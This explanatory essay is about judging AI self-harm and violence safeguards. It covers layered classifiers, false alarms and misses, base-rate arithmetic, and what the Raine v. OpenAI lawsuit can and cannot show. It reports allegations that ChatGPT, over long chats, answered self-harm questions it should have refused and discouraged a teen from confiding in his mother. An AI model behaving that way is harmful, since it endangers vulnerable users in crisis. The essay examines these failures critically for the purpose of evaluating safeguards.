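# Judging AI safeguards whose failures are rare, vivid and public

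## Why a safeguard's failures are seen and its successes are not

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system or an online platform from contributing to harm. Some are part of the model itself, as when developers train a chatbot to refuse to give instructions for self-harm. Others operate outside the model, such as software that scans conversations for signs of danger, employees who read what it flags, and procedures for warning a parent or the police.

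AI safeguards are hard to judge from outside. A failure may hurt someone and often leaves a record, while a success prevents the harm and leaves nothing to record. Public health has long had the same problem. In *The Paradox of Disease Prevention*, the physician Harvey Fineberg (2013) lists reasons why prevention is hard to sell, and near the top are that its success is invisible and lacks drama. According to the newsletter Epidemiology Monitor (2014), he added in a later lecture that people count what happens and not what doesn't.

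Intelligence agencies have a similar problem. In *Remarks Upon Presenting an Award to Allen W. Dulles*, Kennedy (1961) told the staff of the CIA, "Your successes are unheralded--your failures are trumpeted." But an intelligence agency can at least keep a private list of its successes, while the operator of a self-harm safeguard mostly can't, because it doesn't know which users would have come to harm without the safeguard.

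### How a layered safeguard works

When a user tells a chatbot that they no longer want to be alive, the first safeguard is the chatbot's training. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Helping people when they need it most* that since early 2023 it has trained the models behind ChatGPT to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. In the United States, the model also refers the user to 988, the suicide and crisis line. OpenAI calls the whole arrangement a "stack of layered safeguards", in which one layer may work where another fails.

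A classifier runs alongside the model. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes its classifier as a small AI model that scans the content of active conversations. In a typical design, the classifier scores how suspicious each conversation is, and the safeguard acts when the score passes a set threshold. On Claude's website, the safeguard shows a banner with helplines. The banner is also meant to appear for people who may be in no danger, such as users who want to help someone else in distress and users working on fiction with suicide as a major theme, both of which Anthropic lists. A novelist loses very little by seeing a helpline number, so a low threshold makes sense here.

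Some systems also involve other people, which makes mistakes more serious. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative in advance. If the automated system detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, but doesn't see any of the chat. OpenAI concedes that the message may not always reflect what the user is going through.

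Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get similar alerts. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, and that it thought this was better than staying silent.

OpenAI handles threats against other people differently. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context because software can detect a worrying signal but miss what the user meant. The staff may dismiss the flag, pass it on for deeper investigation or ban the user. They notify the police when they see an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In August 2025 OpenAI was not sending self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons, though it later said it might involve them in rare cases when the user is under 18. Under the newest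 changes, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats.

Any of these layers can fail. OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how severe content is, so the system allows something it should have blocked, and that the effect of the model's training can weaken in very long conversations. For example, ChatGPT may give the hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. A reviewer can also misread a case. "The safeguard failed" may therefore refer to an inaccurate score, a badly placed threshold, a bad answer or a human error, and each has a different remedy.

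### Four outcomes and who sees them

Whatever the layers, a safeguard either acts or doesn't, and the person either is in danger or isn't. That gives four outcomes.

| Outcome | Was the person in danger? | What did the safeguard do? | Who usually sees it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught danger | Yes | Acted | The user; sometimes a reviewer or a relative |
| Miss | Yes | Nothing, or handled the case badly | The family; sometimes lawyers, reporters and the public |
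| False alarm | No | Acted | The user; now and then the public |
| Correctly left alone | No | Nothing | Nobody |

When a safeguard misses someone in crisis, that person may die. The chat log may survive word for word, which is seldom true of a talk with a friend, and can become evidence in court. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) mentions the best-known example, a suit that the parents of a 16-year-old Californian brought after his suicide. The misses that become public are those with the worst outcomes and the most complete records. Most probably never do, because some people whom a safeguard overlooks come through anyway, and some families never open the chat history.

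When a safeguard works, the conversation looks ordinary. Someone writes something dark, gets a kind answer and a phone number, and closes the app. The log doesn't show whether they called, or whether they would have been all right without the number.

A safeguard's catches do become public when the police make an arrest. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) recounts, from American reporting, the case of a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who typed into ChatGPT detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend. The automated system flagged the chats, reviewers read them, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years of probation. Even in a case this clear, nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan.

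Other arrests are harder to classify. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's reviewers passed the chat to law enforcement, and deputies arrested her at home. She said afterwards that she uses AI like a diary. Even a verdict on whether she broke the law could not settle whether anyone was in danger, so the case may belong in either the first or the third row of the table.

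Most false alarms are private annoyances that nobody sues over. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) that the company's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users who had no mental health problems.

A few false alarms become scandals, usually because of how people responded to them. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose offensive joke to classmates set off Gaggle, a program that monitors school accounts. The police arrested her the same morning, and according to her mother she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended, and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment".

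Lurye also shows that outsiders rarely see the ordinary false alarms. Companies guard their false-alert rates closely, and the Associated Press obtained data for one school district, in Lawrence, Kansas, only through a public records request. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 alerts about homework. The same officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Both statements can be true, but the second is much harder to check because it depends on what the students would have done.

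### The vocabulary, in round numbers

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users in a given month, and 100 of them are in real danger of hurting themselves. The prevalence of danger among its users is then 0.1%. The classifier flags 800 people. Of these, 80 are in danger, and the other 720 are students writing essays, novelists, and people who make dark jokes.

Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the safeguard flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, here 80 out of 800, or 10%. The company could lower the threshold so that the safeguard acts on weaker evidence.

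| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 80 | 90 |
| Misses | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 720 | 1,710 |
| Correctly left alone | 99,180 | 98,190 |
| Recall | 80% | 90% |
| Precision | 10% | 5% |

The change halves the misses, catching ten more people but adding 990 false alarms. That is probably worthwhile if a false alarm only shows someone a banner, but probably not if it sends the police to their door. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the same tradeoff to medical testing in a footnote: when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

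The denominator is the number of users, conversations or posts in which a failure could have happened. A count of failures means very little without one, since twenty misses would be terrible among 40 people in danger and excellent among 40,000. The choice of denominator also matters. At the original threshold, the invented company could truthfully say that its safeguard misses 0.02% of users, while a critic who counted only the users who need it could truthfully say 20%.

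To measure prevented harm, the example needs two more assumptions. First, if the chatbot did not exist, ten of these 100,000 people would have hurt themselves during the month (the base rate). Second, if the chatbot existed without its safeguard (the counterfactual), the number would still have been ten, with eight among the people the safeguard catches and two among those it misses.

If the safeguard is now switched on at its original threshold, and the support it offers keeps four of the eight safe, six people hurt themselves instead of ten. The prevented harm is therefore four cases.

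An outsider would see six users who came to harm, each with a chat log. In two of the logs the safeguard did nothing, and in the other four its help wasn't enough. Six is below the base rate, but a reporter with only the logs has no reason to know that. Even the company can't identify the four people the safeguard saved, because its records show 796 flagged users who received support and came to no harm, and 792 of them would have been fine without it.

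Now suppose that the support does nothing, and that only six people would have hurt themselves without it, four among those the safeguard caught and two among those it missed. The company's records would still show 800 flags and six people harmed, but the safeguard would have prevented no harm. Nobody could tell from the logs whether it had saved four people or none. Only a comparison with similar people who did not have the safeguard could show that.

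### Three questions that public argument runs together

Whether a safeguard failed in a particular case, how often it fails, and how much harm it prevents overall are separate questions, but people tend to argue as though answering one settled the others. In the invented example, the safeguard failed particular people, missed a fifth of those in danger, and still spared four people serious harm. Another safeguard might miss almost nobody in danger but prevent no harm, because the helpline it recommends doesn't help.

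Senator Josh Hawley's reply to Altman's post about over-restriction shows the confusion. Altman had written that OpenAI could now safely relax most of its restrictions. Hawley asked whether being "pretty restrictive" was why ChatGPT had been recommending that kids harm and kill themselves, Sherwood News reported. Altman was talking about a small burden on many users, and Hawley about terrible individual cases. These points are compatible, because a safeguard can irritate many people who are fine and also miss some who are not, as the invented one does at either threshold. Neither man addressed how much harm the restrictions had prevented.

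Companies also draw conclusions from too little evidence when they claim that their safeguards work. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, examined a post in which OpenAI gave that figure and wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". OpenAI did not say how many users or conversations the figure was drawn from, how many referrals it had made in any earlier quarter, or how many had led to arrests or charges. As support, it linked to two news stories. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The farmer spent 54 days in custody, and his lawyer denies his guilt. The referrals may well have stopped attacks, but no one can check this from what OpenAI has published. The company has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not listed the measures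 it will contain.

Each kind of evidence suits some of these questions better than others. A single case, with its chat log and court papers, can show whether a safeguard failed one person. Probability arithmetic gives the number of misses and false alarms to expect at a given accuracy and prevalence, and so whether one public failure should be surprising. Experiments on judgment measure how people weigh a vivid failure against a rate. Incident counts show that a type of failure occurs and, with a sound denominator, give some indication of how often. Test prompts and audits of real conversations estimate the failure rate directly. To measure prevented harm, researchers need trials and natural experiments, which compare people who had a safeguard with similar people who did not. The record of what companies and governments did after public failures shows what evidence they acted on.

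## What a single case can show

Adam Raine, the 16-year-old Californian whose parents' lawsuit came up earlier, died on April 11, 2025. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26. *Raine v. OpenAI* is a good test of how much one failure can teach, because months of messages survive. But most of what the public knows about those messages comes from one side of the lawsuit, so it matters who made each statement and whether a court has ruled on it.

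### Allegations, admissions and findings

The parents' account appears in the *First Amended Complaint*, an updated version of their lawsuit by Edelson PC, one of their law firms, and all of it is allegation. Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and by late fall he was confiding in it about his anxiety. Over the next months he wrote about suicide more and more explicitly, and told ChatGPT about attempts he had survived. The lawyers acknowledge that ChatGPT often suggested he get help. They object that it then continued the conversation, answered questions it should have refused, and once told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother.

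They allege that a separate moderation system scored every message and image for signs of self-harm. It flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also stored Adam's age. But according to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company already had software that blocked requests for copyrighted text. The system gave the last photograph Adam uploaded, a few hours before his mother found him, a score of 0% for self-harm risk.

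The lawyers present these scores as a record of what OpenAI's systems detected at the time, but they don't explain in that passage how they got the scores. OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so anyone who has the chats could score them afterwards. Scores from a later run would show that the software was able to recognize the danger, but only OpenAI's own records could show that it did so while Adam was alive.

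OpenAI answered the suit on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy but argued that the full chat history shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. He had also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

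According to TechSpot, OpenAI also argued that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT contributed to the harm, because its terms forbid users from seeking advice about suicide. The parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". PC Gamer quoted his statement that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The two sides also disagree about how to read the chats. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted selective portions that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, which kept them from the public. By December 17 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on the rest.

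On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded in the post mentioned earlier that its safeguards can "degrade" during long exchanges, as Daily Journal reported. The admission was about ChatGPT in general, and OpenAI still denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

The court orders made public in 2026 deal only with procedure. In February a judge grouped the case with 11 others to be managed together, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over, and found only that they are complex and suitable for coordination. In August the coordinating judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Late in the year, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI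 Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### How cases reach court

Many more suits have followed. The request for coordination covered the Raines' case and seven others. Five of the eight are about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog. In June 2026 another parent sued over a child's suicide, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*. Florida also sued that month, over a wider range of harms.

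*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints that followed on October 13 and 14, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. Oregon sued in November and asked for at least $2 billion, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Not all of these suits are mainly about self-harm. One of the 13 concerns the collection of children's data, and the states' complaints also cover violence, delusions and poor tax advice.

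The number of suits is a bad measure of harm. The eight October suits by states have the same outside lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one argument than to eight independent observations. Private suits also arrive in batches. Among the 12 cases that the court grouped in February, four from Los Angeles have docket numbers within seven of one another, and three from San Francisco have numbers within three. A jump in the monthly total may therefore reflect when a law firm chose to file.

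A death leads to a lawsuit only if someone finds the chats, the family is willing to sue, and a lawyer thinks the evidence is strong enough. The Raines searched Adam's devices after he died, and their lawyers write that OpenAI's role would otherwise "have remained hidden forever".

A few organizations choose many of the cases that go to court. Tech Justice Law, which describes itself as a strategic litigation and advocacy organization, had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI with its partners when it filed four more in October. Strategic litigation means choosing cases partly for their effect on law and public opinion. In its October announcement, Tech Justice Law (2026) stressed that one of the dead, a 15-year-old boy, had no history of mental health problems and that the police had found no family or emotional cause. If that is true, OpenAI could not use an argument it made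 against the Raines. Choosing such a case is legitimate, but it makes the cases in court a poor guide to the average case.

Reporters also select which cases to cover. CBS News covered one mother's suit under the headline *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. A user who confides in ChatGPT at night and feels better in the morning has no reason to hire a lawyer and gives reporters nothing to cover. This selection doesn't make any single allegation less likely to be true, but it does mean that we could learn almost nothing from even a hundred such cases about how often the safeguard works.

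### What one set of chats can prove

If the chats are authentic and the lawyers describe them accurately, this one case would prove that a chatbot can repeatedly urge a user to get help and still, over a long series of conversations, give answers it should refuse. Engineers and outside testers could also learn from it what to look for, which is very useful when the failure appears only after months of conversation.

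One case can also refute a guarantee, such as a promise that a chatbot never gives instructions for self-harm. Most companies word their claims more carefully. OpenAI wrote that it trains its models to withhold such instructions, which can be true even when the training fails. The Raines' lawyers cite documentation in which OpenAI puts its moderation software's accuracy at up to 99.8%, a figure that a single miss can't contradict.

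According to the complaint, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on a test of self-harm instructions that used one question at a time. A bad answer deep in a long exchange doesn't make that score wrong, but it does show that the score didn't guarantee safe answers in long exchanges. The same model scored 73.5% in OpenAI's later tests with several rounds of conversation, which supports that conclusion.

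The chats could also show which part of the safeguard failed. If the software gave 23 messages a score above 90% at the time, it had detected the danger, and the failure was in what OpenAI's systems did next. More accurate software would not have helped with those messages. A rule for responding to repeated high scores might have, and OpenAI had not yet introduced the alerts to parents and trusted contacts that it now offers. With the last photograph, the detection itself failed, and software that assesses an image in light of the earlier conversation might fix that.

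The numbers the two sides emphasize, 377 flags and more than 100 suggestions to seek help, don't contradict each other. Dividing one by the other doesn't show that ChatGPT responded properly about a quarter of the time, because OpenAI did not say that the suggestions came in reply to flagged messages, and a reply that suggests seeking help may also contain something harmful.

### What the chats leave open

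Adam's chats cannot show how often ChatGPT fails across its users, because they come from only one of them. The lawyers who asked for coordination put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million in August 2025. Some of the other users must also have written about suicide, and Adam's chats don't show how ChatGPT answered them.

It is harder still to know whether Adam would have died without ChatGPT, since even the complete chats of every user would not settle it. OpenAI points out that he had suicidal thoughts for years beforehand. This shows that he was at high risk, but safeguards are meant for people at high risk, many of whom survive.

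The parents' lawyers point to a change in February 2025, when OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. But he was becoming more desperate during those weeks, so the heavier use may have been a cause of his decline, a result of it, or both.

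A jury may still have to decide the Raines' civil suit against OpenAI. Jurors would need to find only that the claims are more likely true than not, and knowing the outcome may lead them to overestimate how predictable it was. A verdict for the Raines would make OpenAI legally responsible for one death, but it would not show how changing a safeguard affects other users.

The complaint does propose a change. It says that until May 2024, OpenAI's rules told ChatGPT to refuse outright when a user brought up self-harm. The company then replaced that rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation and give users space "to feel heard and understood". The lawyers argue that refusal was safer. It may have been for Adam, but another user might take a refusal as one more rejection and tell nobody else, and a third might be annoyed enough to call a friend. Adam began using ChatGPT four months after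 the rule changed, so even his own chats can't be used to compare the two rules.

The same goes for alerts. If OpenAI had warned one of Adam's parents after he sent a certain number of high-scoring messages, he might be alive. To judge that rule, the company would also need to know how many other teenagers would trigger it, how many of them were in danger, and how their parents would respond.

### When one case is enough

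Medical researchers usually rank single cases among the weakest kinds of evidence. But in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (2006), Jeffrey Aronson and Manfred Hauben, two specialists in the side effects of drugs, argued that a single report can sometimes prove that a drug caused an injury, because the injury itself shows the cause. Doctors may find the drug deposited in the patient's tissue. If a kidney stone consists of the medicine the patient was taking, for example, no control group is needed to show that the medicine caused it. Doctors may also find damage at a spot that only the drug could have reached. Physical or chemical tests may confirm how the harm came about, or the germs in an infection may match those in a contaminated product.

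A chatbot's answer meets this condition. If the log is authentic, the harmful text came from ChatGPT as surely as the stone came from the medicine, and there is no rival explanation to rule out. The death doesn't meet it, because suicide usually has several causes and nothing about a death identifies one of them. To link the death to ChatGPT, the Raines' lawyers allege that the manner of Adam's death followed what ChatGPT had described. If they are right, ChatGPT influenced how he died, which is a serious charge in itself, but that doesn't establish whether he would have died without it.

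Doctors can also test a suspected side effect by stopping the drug, watching whether the symptoms fade, and sometimes starting it again. That's impossible when the patient has died, but other cases may come closer to such a test. Two of the October plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, and their lawyers say both are now recovering. If their symptoms faded soon after they stopped using ChatGPT, that would be some evidence that it caused them, though people also recover from psychosis for other reasons. Even the kidney stone, the strongest kind of anecdote, proves only that the medicine can form stones. A doctor can't tell from it whether one patient in a hundred will get them or one in a million.

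A more practical reason to study single cases is that organizations that deal with rare disasters can't wait for a large sample. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (1991), the organizational theorists James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz described how an organization can learn more from one event by examining many aspects of it and having people with different interests interpret it. It can also study near misses and imagine how the event might have gone otherwise. They warned that members of an organization may come to agree on the wrong lesson.

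By this standard, the Raine case is unusually good material. It left a written record of nearly everything that passed between the victim and the product, which few accident investigators get. People with opposed interests have interpreted that record, but the parents and OpenAI each have a great deal to gain from their own reading, and outsiders could not check either reading against the full transcripts while they were under seal.

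The point about near misses is weaker. OpenAI has the chats of users who came close to suicide and survived, but the public does not. According to the complaint, Adam's chats included several near misses, because he told ChatGPT about earlier attempts and said nobody else knew.

Imagining a different course of events is easier with a chatbot than with a plane crash, because engineers can send Adam's messages to a redesigned model as many times as they like and read the replies. This works well for single messages but less well for a whole conversation, because a better reply in January might have led him to write something different in February. Engineers can learn from such a replay whether they have repaired the known failure, but not whether the repair made ChatGPT safer for everyone else.

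### Happier anecdotes and false alarms

The same standard applies to the stories that defenders of chatbots tell. Their best-known figure comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024), which surveyed 1,006 students using the companion chatbot Replika. About 3% of them, or some 30 people, credited Replika with halting their suicidal thoughts. The chatbot they used is now several generations out of date, but people still cite such results as evidence that chatbots save lives.

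The 30 students' claims that Replika saved them can't be weighed against the deaths in the first coordinated lawsuits, though 30 people saved would outnumber those deaths six to one. The students and the Raines are both making claims about what would have happened without a chatbot, and both may be right. Suicidal thoughts often pass, so some of the students would probably have recovered without Replika.

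Unlike a lawsuit, the survey provides a denominator, with 30 out of 1,006 respondents. But it counts only people who were alive and willing to answer, and students whom Replika had made worse were more likely to have stopped using it. A survey of users therefore underrepresents the worst outcomes, which lawsuits overrepresent. The students also credited the chatbot as a whole, so even if the 3% were accurate, it would not show that any particular safeguard had worked.

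A vivid false alarm can mislead people as easily as a vivid miss. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that a San Francisco father had photographed his small son's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the images as child sexual abuse. The company reported him and closed his account, which held years of email and photographs. The police investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account.

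Mark's case is stronger evidence of a false alarm than most, because the police could look at the pictures and the messages to the doctor and establish what had happened. When a self-harm safeguard flags a user, nobody can be sure that the user was never in danger. The case shows that the software can mistake a medical photograph for abuse, and that neither Google's human review nor its appeal process reliably corrects the mistake. Hill found a second father, in Texas, with a very similar story, so Mark's case was not unique.

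Neither story shows how many of Google's reports were wrong, or how many children the correct ones protected. Taken alone, Mark's case is a reason to raise the threshold, and Adam Raine's is a reason to lower it. To decide where to set it, a company needs to know how many mistakes of each kind to expect.

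## The arithmetic of rare events

Companies publish only some of the numbers needed to predict how many mistakes a safeguard will make, so any calculation mixes known figures with guesses. Even a rough estimate can show whether a public failure is surprising and how much testing is needed to rule one out.

### Deaths that would happen anyway

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. UN News (2025) reported that 8.9 of every 100,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021. If that rate, rounded to 9, applied to ChatGPT's users and ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's risk, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or about 1,400 a week.

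*I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* (Roytburg, 2025) describes an interview in which Sam Altman reached nearly the same number. He started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, assumed that 10% of these people use ChatGPT, and got 1,500. His estimate doesn't confirm the other one, because 800 million is about a tenth of humanity, so both calculations take a tenth of the world's suicides. His is higher mainly because he rounded up the weekly total. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* gives 727,000 deaths in 2021, or about 14,000 a week.

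"We probably didn't save their lives," Altman said of the 1,500. That is true by definition, because the number counts only people who died and leaves out anyone who is alive because of a good answer. It includes people who used ChatGPT only for recipes or homework, and nobody knows how many of the 1,500 ever mentioned suicide to it. WHO also reports indications that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others attempt it. If so, about 28,000 users a week would attempt suicide even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would have recent chats on their phones.

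Vaccine researchers' standard way of dealing with such coincidences is to estimate how many illnesses would follow a harmless vaccine by chance. *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety* (Black, Eskola and colleagues, 2009) made such estimates before the mass vaccinations against swine flu in 2009. In the United States, one or two people in a million develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, in any month. If 100 million Americans got the vaccine, more than 200 would develop the syndrome within six weeks even if the vaccine were harmless.

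They also described what happens when people don't know the base rate. In Israel in 2006, four people died within 24 hours of a flu shot, and the news disrupted the vaccination campaign. All four were at high risk because of age and other illnesses. More than one in 1,000 such patients died every week even without a shot, so chance alone would have produced about 20 deaths within a day of vaccination. Probably nobody connected the other deaths with the vaccine, so the difference doesn't mean that it saved 16 people.

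Black and colleagues recommended comparing the number of cases that occur with the number expected, as researchers did during a vaccination campaign in New Zealand. This is much harder for chatbots, because a company usually doesn't learn when a user dies. The expected number is also uncertain. Regional suicide rates range from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, and applying these two rates to all of ChatGPT's users gives about 600 and 1,800 expected suicides a week. The users aren't a random tenth of humanity, and they may be younger, richer or lonelier than average.

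Differences like these can ruin the comparison. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested the method on real vaccine data. In some scenarios, comparisons with unadjusted background rates gave a false warning every time. Adjusting for age and sex, and calculating the background rate from the time of a doctor's visit, reduced the share of false warnings to about half.

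A baseline of 1,400 deaths a week also doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless. If it raised its users' risk by 1%, about 14 more of them would die each week, or 720 a year. Chance alone typically moves a weekly total of this size by about 37 in either direction (the square root of 1,400), so nobody would notice 14 more. Chance matters proportionally less over a year, and 720 extra deaths would be detectable if the baseline were exact. But rounding the rate from 8.9 up to 9 adds 800 deaths a year. A safeguard that lowered the risk by 1% would save 720 people a year and be just as hard to detect.

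Health officials planning for vaccine scares have made both calculations. In *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario*, Deeks, Lim and colleagues (2011) estimated how many cases to expect by coincidence for the 2009 campaign, and how many more to expect if the vaccine did cause the syndrome. Anyone who cites the 1,400 in a chatbot's defense should make both calculations too.

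Masley, an essayist who identifies as a critic of AI, has applied the coincidence argument to reports of chatbot users with delusions. He argues that a chatbot with a billion weekly users must already have many who are prone to religious delusions, and that some of them will express these in their chats. He admits that his numbers are very rough guesses. The argument is a sound explanation of why people with delusions turn up among the users, but it doesn't establish whether the chatbot made their delusions worse.

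Nor can coincidence explain what a chatbot wrote, such as the answers that Adam Raine's parents object to.

### How much one public failure should change our minds

OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that each has one such conversation a week, and that one safeguard fails in 1 of every 10,000 of these conversations and another in 1 of every 100,000. Suppose also that 1% of failures become public. These rates are invented, and the real ones could be much higher.

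If failures are independent and we expect *m* of them, the chance of seeing none is about e⁻ᵐ, where e is roughly 2.718. That gives these results:

| | Fails 1 in 10,000 | Fails 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures expected per week | 120 | 12 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a week | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| Public failures expected per week | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Chance of a public failure in a given week | 70% | 11% |
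| Public failures expected per year | 62 | 6 |
| Chance of a public failure in a given year | Nearly 100% | 99.8% |

Either safeguard will almost certainly fail someone this week, so proof of a failure doesn't help us tell them apart. Finding a public failure in a week we picked in advance is stronger evidence. If we initially thought the safeguard was equally likely to be the better or the worse one, finding one should make us 86% confident that it's the worse one.

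But hardly anyone picks a week in advance. People hear about a case because it's in the news, so they have learned only that at least one failure became public over a long period. If that period is a year, this should move the same person from 50% to barely above 50%.

The number of public cases in a year is far more informative. The worse safeguard should produce about 62 and the better one about 6, so chance would almost never make one look like the other. A count of 25 or more suggests the worse safeguard is in use, and a lower count suggests the better one. A year with no public cases would be surprising with either safeguard, and would suggest that the actual safeguard is better than both or that nobody is looking for failures.

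The weak point is the assumption that 1% of failures become public. If reporters and lawyers became ten times as good at finding them, the better safeguard would also produce 62 public cases a year. Vaccine researchers have seen publicity increase reporting in this way. Black and colleagues warned that one report early in a vaccination campaign can prompt a spate of similar ones, and that people usually underreport problems until publicity makes them more alert. The Raines' lawsuit may have had the same effect, so a rise in public cases since August 2025 is poor evidence that ChatGPT got worse.

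Failures may not be independent either. A bad update to the model could cause hundreds in the same week, so a year's count could depend heavily on whether one happened. The 1.2 million is also uncertain, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially. That matters less, because halving the figure would halve every expected count but still leave at least one failure a week nearly certain under either safeguard.

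Some failures are inevitable at this scale, but a company could misuse this arithmetic to dismiss every failure that way. Reducing failures from 120 to 12 a week would mean that 108 fewer people each week get a dangerous answer when they are thinking about suicide.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Serious violence is much rarer than suicidal thinking, which makes it harder to detect without flagging many harmless people. Suppose one user in a million will commit a serious attack within a year, or 800 people among 800 million users. Suppose also a classifier flags 90% of those 800 and only 0.1% of everyone else.

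The classifier flags 720 future attackers and about 800,000 harmless users. Its precision is 720 divided by 800,720, or 0.09%, so about one flag in 1,100 is correct. Yet the company could truthfully advertise that the classifier judges 99.9% of users correctly.

Even if the classifier flagged all 800 attackers, its precision would rise only to 0.1%. For half its flags to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than one harmless user in a million, a false-positive rate over 1,000 times lower than the example assumes. The base rate is a guess, but even if attackers were ten times as common, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

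Precision depends just as much on the mix of cases in the test. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless users, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%. A precision figure from a balanced test is therefore almost useless for predicting what share of flags will be correct in use.

Researchers who try to predict suicide from medical records have struggled for years with how rare it is. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models scored 0.80 or higher on overall accuracy, but for most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. The reviewers concluded that the models were not ready for use in health systems.

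Newer algorithms have not solved the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies. Depending on the outcome and the type of study, the algorithms flagged 45% to 82% of people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide, and correctly cleared 91% to 95% of the others. They were therefore about 6.5 to 10 times as likely to flag someone in the first group as someone in the second. The same ratio for the imaginary attack classifier is 900, which is generous by comparison.

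To show the effect of the base rate, Spittal and colleagues applied a hypothetical algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10 to different groups. In the general population, where one person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, 0.1% of its flags would be correct. Among people who had just left hospital after self-harm, 2% of whom die by suicide within a year, 17% of its flags would be correct. If the algorithm instead predicted whether those patients would harm themselves again, which 16% do, 66% of its flags would be correct. They still judged such algorithms too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

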